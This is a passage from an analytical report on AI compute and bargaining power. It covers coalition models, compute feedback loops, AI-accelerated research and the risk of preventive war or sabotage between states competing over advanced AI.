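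Given these replies, an American company very probably could not overpower the government with today's models. The replies do not refute Cotra's conditional claim about a sudden acceleration, which depends on how fast the acceleration is and on whether the state keeps other suppliers and some systems that work without AI. Officials who expect a company to become too strong to control may also act against it before then, even when a deal would be better for both sides.

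Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outside inspectors checking both. The sales rule would improve everyone else's outside option, but the government's actions in June had the opposite effect, since OpenAI's staff could presumably use GPT-5.6 while most of its customers waited. Cotra also mentions keeping several companies equally capable, but warns that a tighter race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

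### States that host little compute

Most governments have much less leverage than Washington. According to Segal, countries other than the United States and China accounted for only about a tenth of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025. He notes that a company could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over tax or the regulation of online content.

For such a state, the outside option is often another foreign supplier. Suppose an American company's AI services are worth $10 billion a year to the state, and the company would earn nothing from those resources elsewhere. If a Chinese supplier's offer would leave the state with $6 billion, and the state and the American company split the gain from a deal equally, the state gets $8 billion and the company gets $2 billion. Without the Chinese offer, each would get $5 billion. The offer is worth $3 billion a year to the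 state even if the state never accepts it. The company's share could also be something other than money, such as a lower tax or a vote at an international meeting.

Two suppliers are separate alternatives only if no single government can cut off access to both. In June 2026, the US government first made Anthropic's models unavailable abroad and then limited access to OpenAI's. A foreign government in a dispute with the US could not safely treat one as a substitute for the other. Hosting a data centre would not have secured access to Anthropic's models, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Conner asks whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

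A state can protect itself better by running an open model on its own chips, since nobody can remotely withdraw a copy it already has. Suppose the state has no other supplier and the open model would give it a service worth $4 billion. Its share of a deal with the American company would rise from $5 billion to $7 billion, so it would be worth paying up to $2 billion a year for the chips, even if the state used them only as a reserve. A small amount of compute can therefore give a state considerable bargaining power without making it a serious competitor in AI.

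Withholding models can also hurt the supplier's government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that Washington should use AI exports as economic statecraft rather than merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Buyers that fear such pressure have more reason to look for alternatives, so using the leverage now may weaken it later.

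A few states have a different kind of leverage. The Netherlands hosts little AI compute, but it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Segal describes other middle powers that hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by gaining an advantage in energy, data centres or talent. He doubts this will work if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because the gap between leaders and followers could become permanent. Rapid self-improvement would also make an old open model less and less valuable as an outside option.

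## Coalitions against the largest holder

Companies or states that are too weak to challenge a leader alone can combine against it. But once the leader is gone, the coalition's strongest member may turn on the others, and a company or state that expects this will refuse to join.

### Why some coalitions last

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem for a society where no court can enforce a promise. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members'. A coalition with more than half of the total power can permanently expel everyone else. Its members then divide a prize in proportion to their power, so each wants the coalition's combined power to be as small as possible.

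After a coalition expels the largest holder, its members can expel one another. A coalition is self-enforcing if no part of it is both able and willing to expel the rest. A single player is always self-enforcing, but two players are self-enforcing only if they are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger one has more than half of the pair's power and can expel the other. Three unequal players are self-enforcing if none has more than half of their combined power. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker one refuses. In the model, the least powerful self-enforcing coalition with a majority ends up ruling. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays.

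Suppose four players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to expel the rest. The strongest player cannot rule alone, and nobody can safely ally with it, because it would have more than half the power of any group of two or three and could then expel its partners. The other three have 12 between them, and none has more than half of that, so they join together and expel the strongest player. The player with 5 then gets 42 percent of the prize, compared with 23 percent if all four had shared it.

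When four players have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest expel the weakest. They can work together because none of them has more than half of their combined 21 units. The three weaker players have 13 of the 23 units, enough to expel the strongest, but the player with 7 could then rule alone, so the other two refuse.

Suppose A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 percent of the compute. B and C could expel A, but B would then have 35 of the remaining 55 points and could expel C, so C refuses. Neither B nor C will join A against the other, because A could then expel its partner. All three therefore stay. If A had more than half of the compute, it would expel both and rule alone.

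A is safe here with 45 percent of the power, while the strongest player in the first example has the same share and loses everything. The outcomes differ because of how the rivals' power is divided. The three rivals in the first example are similar in size and keep one another in check, so they can combine against the leader. A's two rivals cannot combine because they are unequal.

Growth can also hurt a challenger. If the player with 5 in the first example grows to 8, the players with 3 and 4 can no longer safely join it. The ruling coalition then consists of the players with 3, 8 and 10, and the player that grew gets 38 percent of the prize instead of 42. *Too Big to Prevail* studies a related case, in which members can renegotiate the split after a coalition forms. It predicts that being too strong can hurt a player, and its experiments support this.

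These predictions assume that players look several steps ahead. If C compared only immediate shares, it would join B against A, because its share of the prize would rise from 20 to 36 percent, but B would then expel it. Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested a similar game in which the most powerful coalition won a prize and divided it in proportion to power. Participants came closer to the model's predictions for farsighted players as they gained experience, which companies and governments may have few chances to do.

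The predictions are also sensitive to small differences in power. Suppose the five leading AI developers had power in proportion to the compute they used at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would rule with 52 percent of the total and expel OpenAI and Anthropic. But if Google DeepMind had 2 percent more compute, it would outweigh Meta and SpaceXAI together, and Anthropic would take Meta's place. The estimates are too imprecise to predict which coalition would form.

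### Groups of 1, 3, 7 or 15

When many players have nearly equal power, only groups of certain sizes are self-enforcing. Suppose their powers differ just enough to give the stronger half of an even-numbered group a slight majority.

- One player is self-enforcing, and two are not, because the stronger expels the weaker.
- Three are self-enforcing, because expelling one would leave an unstable pair.
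- Four, five and six are not, because three members can expel the rest and then stay together. In a group of six, these are the three strongest.
- Seven are self-enforcing. Expelling anyone would take at least four members, and no group of four, five or six would last.

The next size is 15, and each size is one more than twice the previous one. If ten companies of similar size shared control of a decision, seven would expel the other three.

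A stable group can therefore collapse if it loses a member. If one of the seven goes bankrupt, three of the remaining six will expel the others. In a group of three, losing the weakest member lets the strongest rule alone, so the second-strongest has a good reason to keep the weakest in business, even at some cost.

Firms sometimes transfer patents to other firms to help them compete against a mutual rival, as Rowat and Kerber (2014) mention in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) models two players who face the same adversary on separate fronts, and finds that both can benefit when one gives the other part of its budget. Compute suits this kind of help because a holder can rent it to a rival, as SpaceX does, although the holder can also take it back.

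If all players have exactly equal power, half of a group is no longer a majority, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

### When power can change hands

Acemoglu and colleagues keep each player's power fixed, but a state that seizes a rival's chips gains the power that comes with them. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) analyses games in which any coalition can take from a less powerful one, at no cost and with certain success. In the version where wealth is power, a coalition's power is its members' combined wealth.

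One division of the wealth dominates another if the players who would gain from switching to it have more power than those who would lose. Players whose holdings would stay the same do not take part. With three players, the only undominated divisions are those in which one player has everything or two have half each. In any other division, either one player has more than half and can rob the rest, or two players can combine to rob the third, who has less than half.

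Jordan also looks for a stable set, a collection of divisions in which none dominates another and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it. He proved that exactly one such set exists when wealth is power. As Jung (2008) restates the result in *Spatial Pillage Game*, a division is in the set if every holding is either zero or a power of one half, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. The holdings can be unequal, as when four players have 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

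For three players, the stable set has nine members, as Kerber and Rowat (2011) confirm in *A Ramsey Bound on Stable Sets in Jordan Pillage Games*.

| Holdings | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3 |

In the last row, a large holder coexists with two small ones. Suppose A has half of the wealth and B and C have a quarter each. A could take C's quarter if B stayed neutral, but A would then have three quarters and could rob B too. B therefore defends C, and together they exactly match A. B also refuses to help A rob C in exchange for a share of the proceeds, because any gain would put A above half. A has no reason to help B rob C unless A gets a share.

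The two models agree about a holder with more than half of the power, but they disagree about the 45–35–20 split.

| Shares of A, B and C | If power is fixed | If power can change hands |
|---|---|---|
| 51, 35, 14 | A rules alone | A takes everything |
| 50, 25, 25 | All three stay | Nothing changes |
| 45, 35, 20 | All three stay | Any two can take from the third |
| Equal thirds | Any two expel the third | Any two take everything from the third |

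When power is fixed, B and C cannot combine against A because B would still be stronger than C afterwards. When power can change hands, they can take all of A's compute and divide it so that each ends up with half. Neither can then rob the other, so C does not have to rely on B's promises. They could also give B half and leave A and C with a quarter each. A leader with less than half of the compute is therefore less safe when compute can be seized. So is the smallest holder, because A and B can take C's compute and end up with half each. Jordan's result does not predict which pair will form.

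The way a coalition divides its gains can also break it. Suppose that players with 3, 4 and 5 units take the leader's 10. If the player with 5 gets more than 6 of them, it will have over half of all the power and can turn on its allies. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) study models where winners gain power according to their share of the prize. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* finds that self-enforcement can then fail unless the players' powers or the coalitions they can form are limited.

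A voting rule would change the outcome again. In *Majority rule with dollar voting*, Jordan (2003) considers a game in which a coalition can take wealth only if it holds more than half of the total, not just more than its victim. If A has half, any division of the other half between B and C is in the stable set. For example, if B has 30 percent and C has 20, B could rob C in the pillage game but has too few votes to do so here. A majority requirement can therefore protect a small holder from a slightly larger one, if everyone obeys the rule.

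### How well the models fit compute

Both models assume that the more powerful side always wins, which is the extreme case of decisiveness (*m*). In the first example, the three allies have 12 units against the leader's 10. At *m* = 0.6, a typical value in the measurements from games, they would win about 53 percent of the time, and even at *m* = 1.25 only 56 percent, so real allies with such a small lead would be taking a serious risk.

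The allies would also have to use their chips together, and they lose their advantage if coordination uses up a sixth of their combined compute. That could easily happen if their chips have different designs, sit in distant data centres and need different software, or if the allies disagree about what to run.

Power may not rise in proportion to compute. Rowat and Kerber consider a coalition whose power is the sum of the square roots of its members' holdings. With three players, the stable set then contains the split 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 instead of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, because the square root of 2/3 is twice the square root of 1/6. This corresponds to *m* = 0.5 and suits allies that run separate projects whose strengths add up. Two small rivals could then hold off a leader with twice their combined compute. If they pooled their chips in one project, they would be only as strong as a single holder with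 a third of the compute, and so weaker than the leader.

States have sources of power besides compute, such as armies and territory. Rowat and Kerber describe another of Jordan's power functions, which gives each player a fixed amount of power *v* in addition to its wealth. With three players, a leader can take everything from the other two only if its share of the wealth exceeds (1 + *v*)/2. When *v* is 0.2, it needs more than 60 percent. Power that nobody can seize therefore makes a coalition of small holders safer. When *v* is above 1, the larger coalition always wins, and in every stable division two players have half each.

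In Jung's version of the pillage game, players must travel to the same region before they can combine their power. If players can foresee what will follow each move, the stable divisions of wealth are much the same as in the game without regions. But Jung's players can reach any region in one move. Moving a data centre's chips takes far longer, and a leader could use the delay to defeat its rivals one at a time.

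The assumption that seizure always succeeds and brings the seizer no losses also fits compute badly. A company cannot lawfully seize a rival's chips, so the pillage game describes states better than companies. Even a state can suffer losses from seizure, as in the negotiation with North. Jordan's exact halves and quarters are unlikely to last because the world's stock of compute grows so quickly. If A has half and B and C have a quarter each, a single new data centre could put A above half.

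Companies are more likely to exclude a rival from a joint standard or a shared project than to take its chips. The excluded company then keeps its power and may return, which Acemoglu and colleagues rule out. This could make B's promise to C believable. If B and C exclude A and B later expels C, B will face A alone with 35 percent of the compute against A's 45, so B still needs C. But A could also offer C a deal, and would need C just as much. The three would be back in the majority vote discussed earlier, in which they have equal power.

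Courts can also make promises binding. If B and C exclude A permanently, B can then raise its share of the prize from 64 to 100 percent by expelling C as well. For a prize worth $10 billion, a contract that made B pay C more than about $3.6 billion for expelling it would remove that incentive. C could then safely join B, so enforceable contracts may make a leader less secure. They could also help A and C combine against B, and competition law forbids some agreements between rivals. Treaties can do the same between states, but a state strong enough to expel its allies may also be strong enough to ignore the penalty.

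## When influence buys more computing power

The coalition models treat each member's power as fixed, or let it change only by seizure. In practice, a holder of computing capacity that wins a contract, a market or a subsidy can spend the proceeds on chips and enter the next contest with more computing power. Whether its lead grows depends on how much a lead improves the result of each contest and how fast rivals catch up between contests.

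### The feedback condition

The following model is an illustration that nobody has fitted to data. Suppose A and B have computing capacity *x* and *y* and compete for a prize each round. The ratio form divides the prize so that A wins (*x*/*y*)ᵐ times as much as B, where *m* is decisiveness. Both spend all their winnings on compute for the next round, when their old chips are worthless. The next ratio of A's compute to B's is then (*x*/*y*)ᵐ, and its logarithm is *m* times the old one. Unless the trailing side has some other way to catch up, the lead grows if *m* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

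Rivals usually do catch up to some extent through diffusion, the spread of a leader's capabilities through copying, publication, open models or cheaper hardware. To include this, let *x* and *y* stand for effective compute, which also counts how well each side uses its chips. If diffusion removes a fraction *d* of the gap in logarithms each round, then

log(next ratio) = *m*(1 − *d*) × log(current ratio)

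The lead grows only if *m*(1 − *d*) is above 1, which is the feedback condition. The table shows how A's share changes from a 60–40 start with *m* = 1.25, the value measured in Hex.

| Round | A's share, *d* = 0 | A's share, *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 68.8% | 56.7% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 55.9% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 55.2% |

Without diffusion, A gains 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 4.6 in the fifth, and it passes 99 percent in the eleventh. With *d* = 0.3, *m*(1 − *d*) is 0.875, so A's lead, measured in logarithms, shrinks by an eighth every round. The two cases look similar after one round, so it would be hard to tell early on which one we were in.

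To stop the lead from growing, diffusion has to remove more than a fifth of the gap each round at *m* = 1.25, and more than three quarters at *m* = 4. At *m* = 0.6, which is closer to most values measured in games, the lead shrinks even if rivals copy nothing.

### Conquest

In this illustration the loser of a contest still gets something. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) studies a harsher game, in which the winner takes everything the loser has and the loser is out of the game. Each ruler owns a kingdom with some resources and can attack neighbouring kingdoms or remain at peace. An attacker fights with all its resources, and the ratio form gives its chance of winning. If every ruler in turn chooses peace, the game ends.

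Which side gains from a fight depends on *m*. Suppose A has 60 units, B has 40, and the winner gets all 100. At *m* = 1.25, A wins 62.4 percent of the time, so it expects 62.4 units and gains on average by fighting. At *m* = 0.6, A expects only 56 units, so B gains on average. At *m* = 1, both expect what they already have.

When *m* is above 1 and at least three rulers remain, every ruler attacks as soon as it can, and one ruler ends up with everything. Suppose A, B and C have 45, 35 and 20 units, all are neighbours, and *m* is 1.25. A expects about 50 units from attacking C and then B, and B expects nearly 38 from attacking C and then A, so both gain by fighting. C would prefer peace, because it expects only 18.7 units from attacking B and then A. But if C waits until A and B have fought, it faces a single opponent with 80 units and expects only 15, so it also does better by attacking early.

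When *m* is below 1, rulers do better by waiting, and this can preserve peace. Suppose three rulers each have a third of the resources and *m* is 0.6. An attacker has an even chance of winning its first fight. If it wins, it holds two thirds, and the remaining ruler will attack it because the poorer side gains by fighting. The first attacker ends up with everything only 30 percent of the time, so it is better off keeping the third it already has.

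This peace is fragile. With 45, 35 and 20 units, C expects more than 22 from fighting both rivals, so it attacks if nobody else does. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that if one ruler is rich enough, its kingdom becomes too attractive a prize, and the others fight until one ruler is left. They also prove that lasting peace is possible for only some networks and distributions of resources. In their calculations with ten kingdoms, peace was more common when the rulers started with similar resources.

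When the winner of a battle takes only one territory and the loser fights on with the rest, peace is impossible in the cases that have been solved. Defeating a large ruler then takes many victories, so waiting for rivals to merge is less attractive. If two rulers fight to the end, their expected final holdings add up to the total they hold now, so they cannot both expect to lose by fighting, and at least one is willing to fight. This result holds for any contest in which more resources help and both sides face the same odds in the same position. With three or more rulers, the proof requires every territory to border every other.

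Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence about the exponent in real wars, so they analyse both cases. In their model, rulers can use their resources only to fight, and war destroys nothing. Companies can earn money without attacking anyone, so a contest between them may stay peaceful in conditions where the model's rulers would fight.

### When luck decides

At *m* = 1, each side's expected share never changes, but its actual share can change a great deal. Mathematicians describe this with a Pólya urn. Suppose an urn contains 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Red's expected share is always 60 percent, but an early run of red draws makes red more likely in later draws. Red's actual share eventually settles at a level that nobody can predict in advance.

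Proof-of-stake currencies come close to this process. They choose who adds the next block by a draw weighted by the coins each participant holds, rather than by computing work, and the winner receives new coins that count in the next draw. *Do the Rich Get Richer?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) shows that one common version is exactly a Pólya urn. How far a holder's final share can stray from its starting share depends on the size of each reward. We can use the paper's formula to calculate how often a holder that starts with 60 percent of the coins ends up with less than half.

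| Reward per block, as a share of the starting stock | Chance that the leader ends below half |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 100% | 38% |

A small change in the rules can move such a system past the threshold. In the currency NXT, each participant gets one random waiting time per block, which is divided by its stake, and the shortest result wins. Huang and colleagues calculate that a participant with 20 percent of the coins, facing a single rival, wins only 12.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to an *m* of about 1.4 at that split. In their simulations, this participant's average share of the rewards fell to about 2 percent after 10,000 blocks, or roughly nine days, and the system almost always ends in a monopoly.

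Proof-of-work has no such drift in their analysis, and a miner's share of the rewards settles at its share of the compute. But they assume that miners never spend their earnings on more machines. If a miner did reinvest, its case would be much more like the urn.

*Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* (2022) finds that the rich do not typically get richer when there are only a few investors and each has a substantial share. For smaller investors, whether their shares stay stable depends on how small they are and on how the rewards change over time.

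The urn gains one ball per draw, so each draw changes the shares less than the one before, and they settle. The stock of AI compute, by contrast, has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the latest year's additions outweigh everything before them. If all of each year's growth went to a single winner, one holder would end up with nearly everything, and A's chance of being that holder would equal its starting share of 60 percent. In reality, growth is spread over thousands of separate purchases and contracts, which averages out most of the luck, but the luck in one very large contest, such as a race to automate AI research, would not average out.

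### When a leader works harder

So far, both sides have spent whatever they won. But companies also choose how hard to compete, and a leader may relax or a laggard may give up. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) find that the gap between two firms tends to widen or narrow, whichever raises their joint payoff, meaning their combined profits less the cost of their efforts.

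Suppose one company is a step ahead of its rival. If it gets two steps ahead, it will earn $9 billion a year and the rival $1 billion. If the rival draws level, price competition will leave them with $4 billion each. The leader has $5 billion at stake and the rival $3 billion, so the leader has more reason to work hard. The $2 billion difference equals the increase in their joint profits when the gap is wide, from $8 billion to $10 billion. If level companies could instead earn $6 billion each, perhaps because their customers were loyal, the leader would have $3 billion at stake and the rival $5 billion, and the gap would tend to close.

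Profits do not fully determine which firm works harder. In some of the simulations that Budd and colleagues ran, the laggard worked harder even though every other effect favoured the leader. The expected course of the race affects how hard each firm works, and their efforts can then bring that course about. The same market could therefore have one equilibrium in which the leader pulls away and another in which the laggard catches up.

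A leader can also extend its lead when joint profits are constant and neither side can change its effort. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) describes two laboratories that each choose between two lines of research, one slightly more promising than the other. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The laggard can catch up only by choosing a different line from the leader, so it often takes the less promising one and, on average, falls further behind. Economists call this increasing dominance.

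Cabral proves this only for two players and two nearly equal lines of research, and mostly for a leader that is already well ahead. If one line is much better, both players choose it. The model also leaves out that an AI developer with more chips can try both lines at once, which would make it harder for a smaller rival to win by choosing a different line.

### From revenue to chips

For AI in 2026, the feedback from influence to computing power depends on specific links, and researchers have measured few of them. The first is that winning customers helps a developer buy chips. Training a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a developer with more customers can pay for a larger training run while charging each of them less. If this advantage is large enough, it could leave only one or two developers at the frontier. The economists Jai Vipra and Anton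 Korinek examined this question in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) and in a 2025 article on scaling and market structure in *Economic Policy*.

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated. The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 to 71 percent in less than two years, which increased the logarithm of the ratio of their compute to everyone else's by about two thirds. This rise is consistent with feedback but is weak evidence for it, because four of the five had enormous revenues from advertising, shopping or office software before the current AI race and could have bought the chips without winning any contest in AI.

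OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so when they win customers, much of the money goes to the cloud companies that own the chips. A developer's success with its models may therefore strengthen another company's position in hardware. Investors can also buy chips for a developer long before it has any revenue. If they back whoever is ahead, they speed up the feedback between influence and computing power, and if they back a challenger, they weaken it.

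To estimate this link, we would need to know how much a better model raises a developer's revenue relative to its rivals', and how much of the extra revenue the developer spends on new capacity. In the illustration, we assume that winnings and compute rise in proportion.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In the second link, which doesn't depend on customers, a developer can use its models to help build the next ones. Better models and more chips to run them may let it improve faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It argues that, with enough compute, this trend leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It also stresses that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

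OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
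| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

One survey answer in the report comes close to measuring the quantity in the feedback condition. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents. If that judgement is accurate, a team with agents and 70 units of compute does as well as a team with 100 units and no agents, so the agents are worth about 43 percent more compute. Against a rival without agents, a 60–40 lead in compute would become an effective lead of 68–32. But the question was hypothetical, and rivals do have agents.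 If B's agents were as useful as A's, the lead would stay at 60–40. The effect on the race depends on how much better the leader's agents are than everyone else's, which OpenAI's figures do not measure.

Speeding up tasks also does not necessarily speed up overall progress by as much. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI estimated that the agents did 3.1 working days of work for every human working day, but it expected overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest. Work that agents cannot do takes up a larger share of researchers' time as the rest gets quicker. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

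The same report identifies compute as another limit, which may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. A lead in compute could then become more valuable, because if every laboratory had unlimited artificial researchers, the one with the most chips could run the most experiments. The agents also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the top tenth by usage each used at least $23,000 worth.

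Progress of this kind may also spread slowly. A member of the team behind *Research acceleration* warned that, by default, only a few frontier laboratories will see recursive self-improvement happen. Outsiders can study a released model, but they cannot easily copy an internal one or the methods it has discovered. In the feedback condition, *d* would then fall while *m* might be rising.

### Permits, subsidies and rules

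The third link runs through government and is the least measured of the three. Compute can bring money and political access, and governments decide where data centres may go, who gets electricity and who may buy chips. Nobody has estimated how much extra compute a company gets for each dollar it spends on politics. The 2026 election results suggest that campaign money brought a poor return, but companies can also seek permits and exemptions in ways that election results don't reflect.

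A favour matters for the feedback condition only if rivals do not get it. A tax exemption for every data centre in a state makes the whole industry larger without necessarily changing any company's share. A permit for one site, or a grid connection that one company gets first, changes shares directly. Rules that apply to every company can also change shares. A compliance cost of $50 million, regardless of company size, is a small expense for the leader but may exclude a newcomer.

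The stock of compute grows so quickly that a delay can greatly reduce a company's share. Suppose A and B have 60 and 40 units and both would grow 2.5-fold in a year. If B cannot get permits for any new data centres that year, A ends up with 150 units against B's 40, or 79 percent of the total. That is a larger share than A reached after five rounds of feedback at *m* = 1.25. A government could therefore shift the balance faster than the market would by favouring one company, or reverse it just as fast by delaying the leader.

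A rule that restricts one use of compute has much less effect on anyone's share, because the chips can usually be put to another use. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for its new Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI found that the chips allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59 percent in the following week, but about 85 percent of the freed chips went to work on other models.

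### What can hold a leader back

In the illustration, hardware ageing speeds up whatever change is already happening. It helps a leader that wins more than its existing share of new compute and hurts one that wins less, though both have to keep buying chips to stay ahead. Suppose two fifths of each side's compute carries over from the previous round, which is roughly the share of existing AI capacity that is more than a year old. At *m* = 1.25 with no diffusion, A then reaches 69 percent after five rounds, instead of the 78 percent it reaches when nothing carries over. At *m* = 0.6, the old chips slow A's decline, leaving it with 57.6 percent after one round instead of 56.1.

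Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit the leader's advantage in model quality. Suppose they lag the frontier by six months and effective compute triples each year. A rival that uses them would be at most about 1.7 to 1 behind, because effective compute grows by that factor in six months. In the first column of the feedback table, A's lead reaches that limit in the second round. If AI made research ten times as fast and the lag stayed at six months, the limit would rise to about 240 to 1. Downloading a model gives a rival no chips, so the leader could still run more copies of its own.

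Diminishing returns could end the feedback even if rivals did nothing. If AI development followed the pattern of Braun's chess experiment, a lead would grow while budgets were small, then shrink once *m* dropped below 1. A new method could restore the returns to scale, so even with a good estimate of today's *m*, we could not predict how long present conditions will last.

Limits on the supply of chips have more mixed effects. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses a forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI could make computing more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. If everyone pays the same higher price, a buyer with twice as much money as another still gets twice as many chips. However, companies that already own chips gain, and those that rent them lose. A shortage slows the feedback only if the leader cannot turn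 its extra money into proportionally more compute, for example because a manufacturer rations its output to avoid depending on one customer. Let *e* be the percentage increase in compute that a holder gets from winning 1 percent more. The condition for the lead to grow becomes *me*(1 − *d*) > 1, so at *m* = 1.25 an *e* of 0.8 is low enough to stop the growth even without diffusion.

Antitrust law lets regulators block a leader from buying its rivals, but it gives them much less ground to object when the leader spends its own revenue on chips. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because firms may have won their customers fairly by being more efficient. A finding of market power also depends on how regulators define the market, just as OpenAI's compute share depends on which chips one counts.

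The case for intervention may be clearest in a downturn. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a collapse like those of the railway era could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A failing company's chips and customers would go to whoever still had cash, much as a defeated kingdom goes to the winner in the conquest model. The largest holder could then increase its share of computing power while the industry was losing money. Regulators could use merger control to prevent this, but they would have to find another buyer or accept that the failing company's capacity might go unused.

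## What rivals do when they expect a lead to last

When the feedback condition holds, a rival that is behind today can expect to be further behind next year. It may act now, while it still has some strength, even if both sides would do better with a peaceful settlement. It may also speed up its own work and accept more danger.

### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which at least one side will have a reason to break the deal and nobody can enforce it. He compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would like even more to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither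 can trust a truce. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim cannot retaliate later.

A shift in power creates the same problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

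Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this leads to war. Bargaining fails if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, with war as each side's outside option. Suppose that war destroys a fraction *c* of everything at stake and the winner takes the rest. If one side's chance of winning is about to rise by *z*, and both sides care enough about the future, the other side attacks when

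*z*(1 − *c*) > *c*

For example, East and West split benefits of $100 billion a year equally. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 percent of the benefits. East is building an AI system that would raise its chance of winning to 80 percent. If West attacks now, it has an even chance of getting $80 billion a year, worth $40 billion on average. If West waits, East can later demand the $64 billion it would expect from a war (80 percent of $80 billion), leaving West with $36 billion. West therefore attacks, although both would prefer to keep $50 billion each forever.

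If the system would raise East's chance only to 70 percent, West would keep $44 billion by waiting and would not attack. The break-even point is 75 percent. Starting from equal compute, East would need about six times as much as West to reach 75 percent if decisiveness (*m*) were 0.6, and about 2.4 times as much if *m* were 1.25.

Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones. When change is slower, the rising side has more time to make concessions it can deliver immediately, so less depends on promises.

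States can also bargain over compute itself, and then each concession makes the other side stronger. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which one state keeps giving up territory to a rival that uses it to demand more. In the model, the two never fight if each small concession changes their strength only slightly. War can break out when a small concession shifts their strength sharply, for example by handing over a mountain pass that gives its owner a military advantage. Chip exports could have such a point if a certain amount of compute allowed a rival to automate AI research. A state might tolerate many sales and then refuse, or even fight over, the one that would bring its rival to that amount.

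*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument applies only if the declining state expects a large shift in power. A government that expects AI to be only moderately useful has no reason to risk war over it. Fearon himself doubts that the advantage of striking first, a related commitment problem, often causes war by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders with extreme views about that advantage did not reason this way. He thinks the advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

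### Threats to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the fear of a lasting lead may soon produce a kind of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner lasting dominance. If everyone believed the threats, nobody would start such a project, so nobody would have to carry out a threat.

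In the example, East can choose how far to take its AI system. If it knows that West will act once East's chance of winning is about to pass 75 percent, it can stop before that point. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) acknowledges that mutual deterrence has the advantage of slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would last, because states will probably protect their most important AI projects better over time. They think that if the projects became very hard to disable, only the threat of open military force would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, but that this would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. A state could miss a project that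 owed its lead to better algorithms, which are easier to hide than data centres.

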